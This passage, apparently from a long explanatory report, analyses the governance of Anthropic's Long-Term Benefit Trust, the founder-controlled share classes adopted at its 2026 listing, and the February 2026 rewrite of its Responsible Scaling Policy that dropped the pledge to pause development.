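The trustees can also remove the directors they elect, and they advise the board and management. Under their agreement with the company, they can ask for any information or resources reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose, though Anthropic may refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. This right is broader than Zico Kolter's at OpenAI, where he mainly receives what the company's directors receive.

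Anthropic must notify the Trust before it takes certain steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares as examples. An earlier certificate of incorporation required five calendar days' notice before a sale of half the voting power. The OpenAI Foundation has to give the attorneys general 21 days' notice. Five days is long enough for trustees to ask their directors to object, but not to study a complicated sale. The trustees have no veto of their own, so the notice is useful only if their directors act on it.

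The trustees also cannot dismiss the chief executive. Shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* quoted an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the Trust "could not remove the CEO or President (or any other employee of Anthropic)". TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that the company's general counsel, Brian Israel, was telling worried investors and customers that what had happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic. NDTV Profit found no direct power of dismissal in the 2026 prospectus either.

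Both statements are accurate about the Trust but incomplete about Anthropic, whose board can dismiss the chief executive with four of its seven votes. Trustees who wanted a new chief executive could ask their four directors to vote for one, and replace any who refused. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at the University of Toronto who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that she thought a crisis like OpenAI's could happen there too. It would take longer, because the trustees and directors would have to agree. The delay would allow more time to prepare an explanation and a successor, which OpenAI's directors lacked, but it would also give the chief executive more time to rally staff and investors.

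The trustees can influence their directors without resorting to dismissal. If testers found that a model could help someone make a virus, as in the earlier example, the trustees could tell their directors that they expected a delay. They could not order one, because each director has a separate legal duty to balance the interests involved. Directors who know the trustees can remove them may also ask for the test report without being prompted. Similarly, Anthropic said it expected the trustees to leave ordinary business alone and to make sure that leaders had a reason to test for catastrophic risks instead of putting speed to market first.

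### Who has served

| Trustee | Position when appointed | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | September 2023 | Still chair in October 2026 |
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive of RAND, a policy research organisation | September 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | September 2023 | April 2024 |
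| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive of Evidence Action, a global health charity | September 2023 | January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US, a charity | September 2023 | January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | No departure known |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January 2026 | No departure known |
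| Ben Bernanke | Economist and former chair of the Federal Reserve | 2026 | Serving in November 2026 |

Matheny left to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left to work on AI safety for the US government. The remaining trustees appointed no replacement until Fontaine joined in June 2025, so the Trust had only three of its intended five members for 14 months. It fell back to three in January 2026, when Bahl and Robinson left and Cuéllar joined. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), a New York Times report, describes a five-member body. That may be the intended size rather than the actual number of trustees, since Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the prospectus says only that the Trust is meant to have five.

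The trustees were slow to fill board seats as well.

| Director chosen by the Trust | Background | Joined the board | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Chief executive of the software company Confluent | May 2024 | Resigned in May 2026 |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | Lead independent director |
| Chris Liddell | Former White House official under President Trump | February 2026 | Safety and risk committee |
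| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug maker Novartis | April 2026 | Safety and risk committee |

Anthropic did not say who had chosen Liddell. loops worked it out by elimination, since every other seat belonged to somebody else.

The Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board in November 2024, but the directors it had chosen did not hold a majority of the filled seats until Narasimhan joined 17 months later. Kreps resigned the following month, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and his seat was still empty on 7 October 2026. By that date, the Trust had used its most important power in full for about a month.

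The empty seat mattered because Anthropic's certificate gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie. With seven directors, the Trust's four could outvote the other three, who were Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, the investors' representative. With six, the sides were three to three, and Dario Amodei could settle any disagreement between them. According to loops, he would lose the deciding vote on questions where he had a conflict of interest, such as his own dismissal. But a tied motion to dismiss him would fail anyway.

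Such appointments can reasonably take time. Almost every large technology company is Anthropic's customer, supplier, investor or rival, which rules out many of the people who know the business, and a poor director can do more harm than a vacancy. Still, the trustees were a director short throughout the summer and autumn of 2026, while Anthropic was preparing to list its shares and drafting new rules about who would control it.

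### From AI safety towards government and finance

In 2023 Anthropic said the trustees had expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The members known to have joined since then are a national security specialist, a former justice of California's supreme court and a former central banker. After a close reading of the company's prospectus, the AI newsletter writer Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

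The change in the trustees' backgrounds is smaller than their job titles suggest. Of the first five trustees, only Christiano did technical research on controlling AI systems, so the number of trustees with that background fell from one to none. Matheny ran a policy institute, and the other three ran charities. The early Trust did have a connection to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI catastrophe. TheWrap counted at least two trustees with ties to the movement, Christiano and Robinson, and both have left.

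Bernanke and Cuéllar may be better than alignment researchers at the Trust's main task, choosing directors and judging their performance. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve, which the law protects from politicians so that it can make unpopular decisions, during the 2008 financial crisis. Cuéllar helped lead California's working group on the most advanced AI models. Both also have more leverage because they are well known outside the industry. If Bernanke resigned in protest, for example, investors would quickly hear of it. Trustees from several fields are also less likely to share one movement's blind spots.

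When managers and testers disagree about what a result means, trustees can request information, but a trustee who has never evaluated a model may not know what to ask for or notice what is missing from the answer. OpenAI's directors had the same problem in 2023. The way the Trust chooses its members could also move it further from technical safety, because trustees look for successors after hearing the chief executive's views, and people tend to recognise merit in candidates who resemble them.

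Since December 2023 the Trust has had at least one vacancy most of the time, so the trustees could have added an alignment researcher without turning away Bernanke or Cuéllar. They could also use their right to company resources to pay for an independent technical adviser, and may already have done so without announcing it.

All four directors they chose had run or managed large organisations. Narasimhan's industry may be the most relevant, because a drug company has to finish safety trials before it can sell a drug. The four resemble the business leaders whom Microsoft proposed for OpenAI's board in 2023, but no investor is known to have vetoed other candidates for Anthropic's. A company of this size may simply need directors who can supervise its finances, whoever picks them.

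### How shareholders could change or overrule the Trust

Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and wanted to be able to fix a bad design, so the lawyers included ways to change it. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could too, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect most of the board, because after that the trustees would have been negotiating with people they had chosen. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could also change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe", and it matters most if the trustees and the shareholders seriously disagree.

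The announcement did not say how large the supermajority had to be, but Zach Stein-Perlman found the figures in the company's certificates of incorporation. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026), an entry on a reference site that uses an AI model to check its claims, reports that until November 2025 shareholders needed either 75% of the votes, excluding the Class T stock and some non-voting shares, or separate majorities that included the founders and preferred investors. According to the entry, the threshold then rose to 85%, with an alternative that required 75% of the voting common stock held by the founders.

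Raising the threshold for changing the Trust from 75% to 85% of the votes makes the Trust safer, because opponents can block a change with just over 15% of the votes instead of just over 25%. The alternative route reduces that protection, since a change the founders support may not need 85%. The founders, whom the Trust was supposed to supervise, were therefore the people most able to weaken it, although they still needed others to agree.

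Stein-Perlman found a second obstacle in the certificate, which also required three-quarters of the directors to approve any amendment affecting the Trust. On a board of seven that means six votes, so at least three of the four directors elected by the Trust would have to support weakening it. If one of the Trust's seats were empty, the rule would require five votes out of six, and the support of two of its three directors would be enough. These counts apply only if the rule survived the later amendments.

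Neither obstacle settles the matter, because the Trust has its own founding document, the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Stein-Perlman concluded that most of the shareholders' power over the trustees probably lay there, and loops came to the same view from the certificate that Anthropic adopted in September 2026. The certificate gave other shareholders no way to override the Trust, and converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent. Any mechanism for dismantling the Trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement. If a supermajority could rewrite that agreement, it might, for example, let the company pick the trustees. The Class T stock would keep all its votes, but trustees who no longer disagreed with management would cast them.

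A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, appears to include the Trust. It might restrict whom the trustees can elect, or it might cover something routine. loops thought Anthropic might release both documents as part of the listing, but argued that a company with a public purpose should have released them sooner.

Stein-Perlman at first worried about another clause, which lets the company, and groups of shareholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough, go to court to enforce the Trust. He feared that owners could use it to control the trustees. Someone he consulted told him that it was a normal feature of Delaware law and would matter only if trustees broke the Trust's rules. However, those rules require trustees to weigh shareholders' financial interests, so investors could accuse trustees who insisted on an expensive delay of failing to do so. Members of the public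 could not sue trustees for favoring shareholders.

### What the 2026 prospectus changed

Anthropic reorganised its shares when it went public. Class T stock still elects and removes a majority of the board, but it has no economic rights and generally no vote on anything else. A Founder LLC belonging to the seven co-founders received 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. Other employees are to hold Class E stock, which also has no economic rights and carries votes on limited matters. The Information had reported beforehand that the employees' votes would break ties on some corporate issues, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026).

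Mowshowitz read these terms as allowing the founders, together with the employees, to overrule the Trust. The published accounts of the prospectus do not describe such a vote, but they make his reading plausible. The founders' 50.1% is enough to win any ordinary vote, so employees' votes can make a difference only where a simple majority is not enough or where the rules require the employees' separate approval. Under the earlier certificates, changing the Trust without its consent was such a case, and one way of doing it already depended on the founders. The reports leave out how many employees would have to agree, whether ordinary shareholders would also vote, and whether "overrule" means cancelling one decision or changing the Trust itself. Without those details, it would be wrong to say that the founders and staff can set the Trust aside whenever they like.

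If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's employees can use a formal vote to apply the kind of pressure that OpenAI's employees applied by threatening to leave. The vote could also restrain the founders, who would have to persuade staff, some of whom joined for the company's reputation on safety. But employees tend to own ordinary shares, and they would be voting on whether to remove a body that might delay their most profitable product.

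Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who doubted the value of OpenAI's public-benefit status, told the New York Times, in an article republished by The Irish Times, that the changes had "watered down" the Trust's authority but did not "fundamentally change the governance of the company". He pointed to a board committee under the founders' control that can help to overrule one of the Trust's four appointments. Those four make up a majority of the seven-member board. If the founders could keep the Trust's choice out of that seat, the Trust would freely choose only three directors, who would need another vote to win. The effect depends on whether the committee can reject successive candidates or object only once, which the article does not explain.

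The Trust's control over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, The Standard reported, so it does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on its nominating committee. The Trust is meant to be independent of management, but its control over the board has allowed management a say in who becomes a director.

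According to the prospectus, if the Class T stock disappears or passes to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit. Those provisions are a much weaker protection than the Trust because they leave directors free to choose profit after a proper discussion. Anthropic said it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", which is reasonable for a company that may exist for decades. But a later management that found the Trust inconvenient could give the same reason.

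### The record so far

There is no public evidence that the Trust has ever opposed Anthropic's management. As far as outsiders know, it has not removed a director, published an objection or asked for a delay. When Bahl and Robinson left, both praised the company's leaders, and Robinson said he was impressed by how far the leaders' commitment to safety had endured as Anthropic grew. These comments appeared in the company's own announcement of their departure (Anthropic, 2026), which was unlikely to include criticism.

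The Trust's clearest test came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic's rules have required the board to consult the Trust before changing the policy. No trustee is known to have objected. The trustees may have agreed that the old pledge was unworkable, pressed for stricter wording and obtained some of it, or let the change through without much discussion. The Trust had chosen about half of the directors at the time, so it had considerable influence if it wanted to use it.

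The trustees had an even more direct interest in the changes before the listing, which affected their own power. Under the 2023 rules, nobody could materially alter the Trust's rights without the trustees' consent, except through the failsafe. Nobody has reported that shareholders used the failsafe, so if the changes Fried describes were material, the trustees probably agreed to them. They could have had a good reason, because the founders' special share keeps stock-market investors from electing the rest of the board, and that might protect the mission better than the small amount of authority the trustees gave up. They have not publicly explained their thinking.

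The Trust's public silence is weak evidence that it is passive, because it works in private. A trustee who persuades the chief executive to run one more test will not announce it, because an announcement would embarrass the chief executive and make the next conversation harder. Suppose a diligent Trust would have had a 10% chance of a public quarrel with management by now, and a passive Trust no chance. Someone who started by thinking the two equally likely should now put the chance that the Trust is diligent at about 47%, down from 50%. The 10% is a guess, but silence would be much stronger evidence of passivity only if diligent trustees often quarrelled in public.

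OpenAI's safety committee asked for two delays, which outsiders know only because its chair had to testify in a lawsuit. Anthropic's trustees have not had to testify, and the Trust has no duty to publish reports. Without revealing any secrets about the company's models, the trustees could report how often they asked for information, whether the company refused it, and how often the company made a decision they had advised against.

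The appointments are better evidence than the silence, because the trustees control them and anyone can count them. The trustees took seventeen months to fill a majority of the board, and another vacancy followed. That is a poor performance by a body with few other duties. It does not show that the trustees gave way to management, but managers lose less from a slow Trust than from a quick one.

Investors did not seem worried that the Trust would cost them money. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, took many calls from investment managers before the listing and told the New York Times that few asked about the governance structure. "You have to own it," said Paul Abrahimzadeh of the investment firm 1789 Capital. "The question is at what price?" Underwood expected the company to choose safety over profit and thought this might put some buyers off. Anthropic warned in its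 prospectus that it might delay or give up opportunities for the sake of its public benefit. Buyers may have judged that the trustees would rarely interfere, or they may not have cared.

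## Founder votes at Anthropic, and what changes when the founders leave

Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 raised more money than any before it. The investors who bought shares in the offering cannot win a general shareholder vote that most of the founders oppose.

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The company sold shares at $83 each, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and raised $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Six technology companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. At $83, the existing shares were worth about $1.1 trillion. The better-known figure of $1.5 trillion is the "fully diluted" value, which also counts shares that could still be issued through options and similar rights.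 The price closed at $97.17 on the first day, which raised the two figures to about $1.3 trillion and $1.8 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

The founders together sold more than 23 million shares, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Each sold about $280 million worth, or 1.4% of their stake, and must wait up to a year to sell the rest.

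### Who votes on what

Anthropic uses several classes of shares to separate voting power from financial ownership. The "general vote" in the table covers the election of three of the seven directors and most other shareholder decisions.

| Shares | Who holds them | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | Public investors, founders, employees and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
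| Class E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | None |
| Class F (one share) | Founder LLC, an entity of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | The founders' financial stake is in their Class A shares |
| Class T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |

Anthropic's strategic partners also have shares with minimal voting rights, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

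Class A shares carry 49.9% of the general vote. Each founder owns about 3.2% of those shares, which gives each of them 1.6% of the vote, the figure that Financial Express gives. Together, the seven founders have 11.2% of the vote through Class A and another 50.1% through Class F, or 61.3% in total, though they own only about 10% of the company.

A majority of Founder LLC's members decides how it votes, so four founders are enough to control its vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. Even if the other three founders and every other shareholder opposed them, those four would win by 56.5% to 43.5%, although they own less than 6% of the company. Anthropic told Class A buyers in its prospectus that they could not change the result of a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote".

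The founders needed special votes because they had split their ownership almost evenly. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that an even split among seven people leaves each with a modest stake. Together they own about 22% of Class A, a percentage that shrinks with every sale of new shares, while the Class F percentage is fixed. Anthropic said in the prospectus that nothing would dilute the founders' votes and that these did not depend on how much of the company they owned, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report.

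Anthropic says no listed company has a directly comparable structure. Palantir, a data-analysis company, came close in 2020, when it gave its three founders a special class of shares whose votes adjust to give them just under half of the total. But Palantir's founders must keep a minimum number of shares.

### What happens as founders leave

The Straits Times reports that Founder LLC consists "initially" of the seven co-founders, so its membership can change. Financial Express reports that each "continuing founder" has one vote but does not define the term. Companies with similar arrangements often test whether a founder still works there, sits on the board or owns enough shares. A founder who gave up a management job but stayed on the board would lose the vote under an employment test but keep it under a test that counted board membership.

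Not everyone who helped build Anthropic from the start belongs to Founder LLC. Benjamin Mann has worked at the company since January 2021, and it acknowledged in its prospectus that people often call him a co-founder. But Protos reports that he is not a member of Founder LLC and has no say in how it votes.

The word "continuing" suggests that the vote of a founder who leaves lapses rather than passing to an heir or successor. The remaining founders would then direct the same 50.1% between them. The table assumes that nobody takes a departing founder's place.

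| Founders remaining | Votes needed to direct Class F | Possible tie |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | None |
| 6 | 4 | 3–3 |
| 5 | 3 | None |
| 4 | 3 | 2–2 |
| 3 | Class F has probably ended | None |

The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of the seven founder votes. If they voted together today, they would need two more votes for a majority. If five founders remained, including both siblings, they would need one more, and if four remained, the other two could not outvote them.

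Class F ends once most of the co-founders have left, according to Reuters, whose report on the filing gives no exact number. Read literally, that would happen when the fourth of the original seven leaves. Class A shareholders would then decide the general vote.

Anthropic would also change to a classified board, with three groups of similar size serving three-year terms. A board of seven would split into groups of two, two and three. Under Delaware law, shareholders could then remove a director mid-term only for cause, such as serious misconduct, unless the company's certificate said otherwise. Most large American companies have moved away from classified boards this century and now elect every director each year.

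The Trust would still elect four directors, and no other group would have a guaranteed majority of the general vote. Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

Suppose, as a rough approximation, that each founder has the same chance of leaving every year, independently of the others. At 10% a year, there is an even chance that at least four of the seven will leave within about six and a half years. At 5%, it takes about thirteen and a half. The lower rate fits the founders' record better, because the chance that all seven would still be there five years after 2021 is about 17% at that rate, compared with only 2.5% (0.9³⁵) at the higher one. But people who have worked together for so long may also leave together, perhaps after a quarrel or once they can sell their shares, and Class F could then end abruptly.

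### Three kinds of departure and a takeover bid

If one founder left, little would change at first. The other six would still control the general vote, and four of them would still have to agree. But they might split three to three, and the press reports on the prospectus do not explain how Founder LLC would vote in a tie. If it abstained, Class A shareholders would decide, and the departed founder could vote as one of them. If the chief executive had a casting vote inside Founder LLC, he would decide. A safety commitment would also have lost one of its seven defenders, and which founder left might matter more than how many did. For example, losing Chris Olah, who leads research into how models work internally, would affect safety work more than losing a founder who ran a commercial department.

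If most of the founders left, investment funds and other Class A shareholders would gain real influence for the first time, because they could elect three directors. The classified board would slow them down. If each class of directors included one of the three seats, filling all of them would take three annual meetings. The managers by then might be people who had made none of the original promises, and they would answer to a board whose majority the Trust had chosen. The trustees' slow appointments and lack of technical expertise would matter most at this point. While the founders control the general vote, the board has at least three directors they picked, even if the trustees choose poorly. After the founders left, scattered shareholders would fill those three seats. The departed founders could still vote their own Class A shares, but they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity,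 so their share of the vote would probably shrink.

If the board replaced only Dario Amodei, Class F could not prevent this, because four directors would be enough to dismiss him. Depending on what "continuing founder" means, he might keep his vote in Founder LLC and help to choose three of the directors who supervised his successor. The successor would not get any part of Class F by taking the job. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes through his own shares and would keep them if he stepped down. A hired chief executive at Anthropic would have no such votes, so they would have to persuade directors chosen by other people before dropping a safety commitment, and would be easier to dismiss than Zuckerberg for defending an expensive one.

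The six remaining founders could respond by replacing their own three directors, but that would not reverse the dismissal. Dissolving the Trust would be a stronger response, but it needs the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority of shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). A single founder who agreed with the dismissal could therefore block the dissolution. It is unclear from NPR's account whether a founder who has left would still have to approve.

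A hostile bidder could buy every share on the market while Class F existed and still lose the general vote. UA.News reports that Anthropic warned investors that its structure could hinder an unwanted takeover or an attempt to remove directors. After Class F ended, the bidder could win the general vote by buying Class A shares. Each founder's holding of about 240 million shares is 3.2% of Class A, which implies that the class has roughly 7.5 billion shares, a little over half of all Anthropic's shares. Half of the class would have cost about $365 billion at the first day's closing price, and a bidder would normally have to offer more than that.

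For that money, the bidder would be able to fill three of the seven seats, possibly one a year. The Trust's four directors could still refuse a merger, which needs the board's approval under Delaware law, and directors of a public benefit corporation do not have to accept the highest price. The Trust would therefore be a greater obstacle than the classified board.

The classified board would become crucial if the Trust had also gone and shareholders elected all seven directors, because the bidder would then need two annual meetings to win four seats. Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian (2002), in *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards*, studied hostile bids for American companies from 1996 to 2000 and found that no bidder had won control through director elections at a company where a classified board worked as intended. But a board that had already lost interest in safety could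 use the same delay to keep out a more careful owner.

### Why Anthropic chose the founders, and who could stop them

Anthropic wrote in its filing that the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". A Reuters report in The Straits Times gives this some support, noting that the group has stayed united since founding the company and that Anthropic warned investors its leaders might make decisions that conflict with investors' financial interests in the short, medium or long term. Dario Amodei said at the listing that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start.

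Class F also deals with the takeover problem that Hart and Zingales described, because small shareholders at Anthropic have no control to sell while Class F exists. The company can accept a bad quarter to run a long safety test, and no fund manager can replace the board over it.

Control of Anthropic is also less concentrated in one person than at other founder-controlled technology companies. Musk alone dominates SpaceX, which listed in June 2026, whereas Amodei needs three other founders to win a vote. If one founder changed their mind about safety, the others could outvote them, though this protection works best while all seven founders remain.

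The usual objection is entrenchment, where people keep power after they have stopped using it well. Under the terms UA.News describes, a founder could sell most of his shares and still help direct 50.1% of the vote. Public shareholders could do little except sell their shares, or sue under the public benefit rules and probably lose.

Founder control also blocks shareholders who want more caution. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. According to The Straits Times, it had for years resisted activist shareholders who tried to raise the issue at its annual meetings. Zuckerberg's votes protected the company from them as well as they would have from investors who cared only about profit. A pension fund that wanted Anthropic to test its models for longer would face the same barrier.

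If the founders lost interest in the mission, the Trust would be the main check. Its directors could dismiss founders who held management jobs, but press accounts of the prospectus describe no way for trustees to take Class F away from founders who still qualify for it. The founders' votes have no expiry date, and each of their stakes was worth more than $20 billion after the listing. A three-month safety delay that cost 0.4% of the company's value, as in the earlier example, would cost each founder more than $90 million at the first day's closing price and a trustee nothing. Most of the founders' loss would eventually fall on the charities to which they have promised their shares, so it may matter less to them than to other owners. Even so, the people with the most durable votes have a strong financial reason to prefer speed.

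Roberto Tallarita, the corporate law professor, is more worried about an alliance inside the company. He told NPR that in a dispute over whether to hold back a very advanced model for a few months of extra tests, it would be possible for "the founders and the employees to basically ally against the trustee" and neutralise its control rights, though he did not predict that they would. NPR's description of the terms does not make clear how much help the founders would need. If Class F counted in the shareholder vote on dissolving the Trust, its 50.1% would be enough by itself, so Tallarita's mention of employees suggests that the founders need other votes. Employees would have money at stake, as NPR estimated that Anthropic's 5,300 employees owned $232 billion of its equity between them.

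In June, before Anthropic published its filing, Fortune reported that a supermajority of investors could end the Trust. Under the terms at the listing, investors cannot do so unless every founder agrees. This protects the trustees better from the stock market, but it makes them more dependent on the founders, whom they may one day have to overrule.

Tallarita also discussed the filing in November with Frazier (2026) in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, a podcast episode from the legal publication Lawfare. They asked what would make a commitment to safety precautions last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Founder votes are one answer, if the founders want to keep the commitment.

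### Founder control as companies age

Several studies of companies with unequal voting shares have found that the benefits fade. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) compared American companies with two or more classes of voting shares to similar companies with one. Investors valued the companies with unequal votes more highly on average at the time of listing, but this advantage had disappeared six to nine years later.

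*Sticking Around Too Long?* (Kim and Michaely, 2019) examines performance as well as price. Young companies with unequal voting rights were at least as efficient as their single-class rivals, but as they matured they fell behind in profit margins, innovation and output per worker. This may be because a founder's knowledge of the product is most useful while the company is still building it. Success also allows founders to sell shares without giving up votes, so they lose less money when they make mistakes.

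Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017) argued in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* that these costs grow until they outweigh the benefits, and that founders have an incentive to keep control even then. One of their examples was Sumner Redstone, who controlled the media company Viacom into his nineties, when people close to him were in court over whether he was mentally competent. They recommended that founders' extra votes expire after a fixed period unless the other shareholders renewed them. Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reached a similar view in *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2018). His office found that, seven or more years after listing, companies whose founder votes had no end date traded at a significant discount to companies whose founder votes had one. Companies choose their own terms, though, so the discount may partly reflect better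 management at companies whose founders accept an end date.

These studies measured share prices and efficiency, not whether companies kept their promises. A founder who gave up a year's profit to finish a safety test would look like a bad manager in this data. Low valuations at older companies could partly reflect spending on goals that shareholders did not share, although the decline in innovation is harder to explain that way. The findings also come mainly from companies controlled by one person or family. If the judgement of one member of Founder LLC were failing, six colleagues could outvote them, whereas nobody at Viacom could outvote Redstone.

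The founders' extra votes at Anthropic end when enough founders leave, regardless of the date. This fits the company's argument that the votes exist for the sake of particular people, but it does not address founders who stay too long. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large pension funds, wants unequal votes to end within seven years of a listing. That rule would require Anthropic's founders to ask the other shareholders for an extension by November 2033, while the current arrangement may leave them still voting the Class F share in the 2050s.

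## Commitments rewritten while the same leaders stayed

Founders' voting power can stop new leaders from dropping a safety commitment, but the founders can still drop it themselves. All seven of Anthropic's founders were still in their jobs in February 2026, when the company dropped its pledge to pause work that it could not make safe. OpenAI and Google had each loosened a commitment a year earlier, also without replacing the chief executive. We would expect cases like these if competition weakens commitments regardless of who is in charge.

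### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework, in September 2023. These frameworks are a company's published rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic's policy required the company to put stronger safeguards in place before it went further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

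Anthropic's pledge always had an exception. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival bringing the world close to catastrophe. Anthropic began weakening the pledge in October 2024, 16 months before dropping it, by extending the exception to cases where another developer was about to cross one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The wider exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund write that Anthropic never corrected the common impression that the pledge was binding.

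Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company had previously committed to security strong enough to stop a hostile government from stealing a model, but the new policy makes this a recommendation to the industry instead.

Anthropic now promises to delay its work in only two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The second situation is when every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. Anthropic must then do at least as well as they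 do.

Neither promise covers a race against careless rivals who are close behind, which is when a delay would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage. The promise that applies when Anthropic is ahead also ends once the company no longer believes it has a "significant lead". Suppose Anthropic is five months ahead and considers any lead under two months insignificant (the policy gives no number). If its rivals keep working, the promise would end three months into a pause, whether or not the safeguards are ready. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Dario Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, Anthropic may seldom have a lead long enough for the promise to matter.

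Anthropic has replaced the old pledge with a list of safety goals, which it does not treat as binding, and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models. If it justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that rivals' models make the danger unavoidable, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The trustees have few other veto powers. In April, Anthropic (2026) also let them request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers.

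Under the current policy, a successor to Amodei would therefore need the trustees' consent for some of the most worrying decisions. But the chief executive and the employee responsible for the policy can propose changes to it, and the board only has to consult the Trust before approving them.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If one careful company stops while the others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do useful safety research.

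Anthropic (2026) also cited problems with its own tests. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials took so much time that more capable models had appeared before the results came in. The company added that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that one company might not be able to build the strongest safeguards alone. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger an expensive pause.

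A company with no rivals would also worry about uncertain tests, but it could wait for better ones. Competition made waiting harder, so doubt about the tests became a reason to loosen the rules. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Companies have an obvious interest in blaming rivals for unpopular decisions. Still, Anthropic's stated reason closely matches the main alternative to leadership turnover as an explanation, and turnover can't explain the decision because the same leaders were in charge.

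Critics objected more to the broken promise than to the reasoning. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the old policy when making important decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that AI companies had spent years stalling regulation and so helped create the race they now cite, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, which relays Axios. The charge is weaker against Anthropic than against some other companies, because Anthropic supported California's AI safety law.

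Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also point out that the change did not lower any safeguard already in place. But they thought it would reduce public scrutiny, which they saw as a real loss. Releasing a model in breach of a written pledge would have drawn attention from the public and perhaps regulators, while a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptably high and explains why it is going ahead will draw less. They also feared that other companies would use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their own rules without publishing anything in return.

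### OpenAI and the least careful rival

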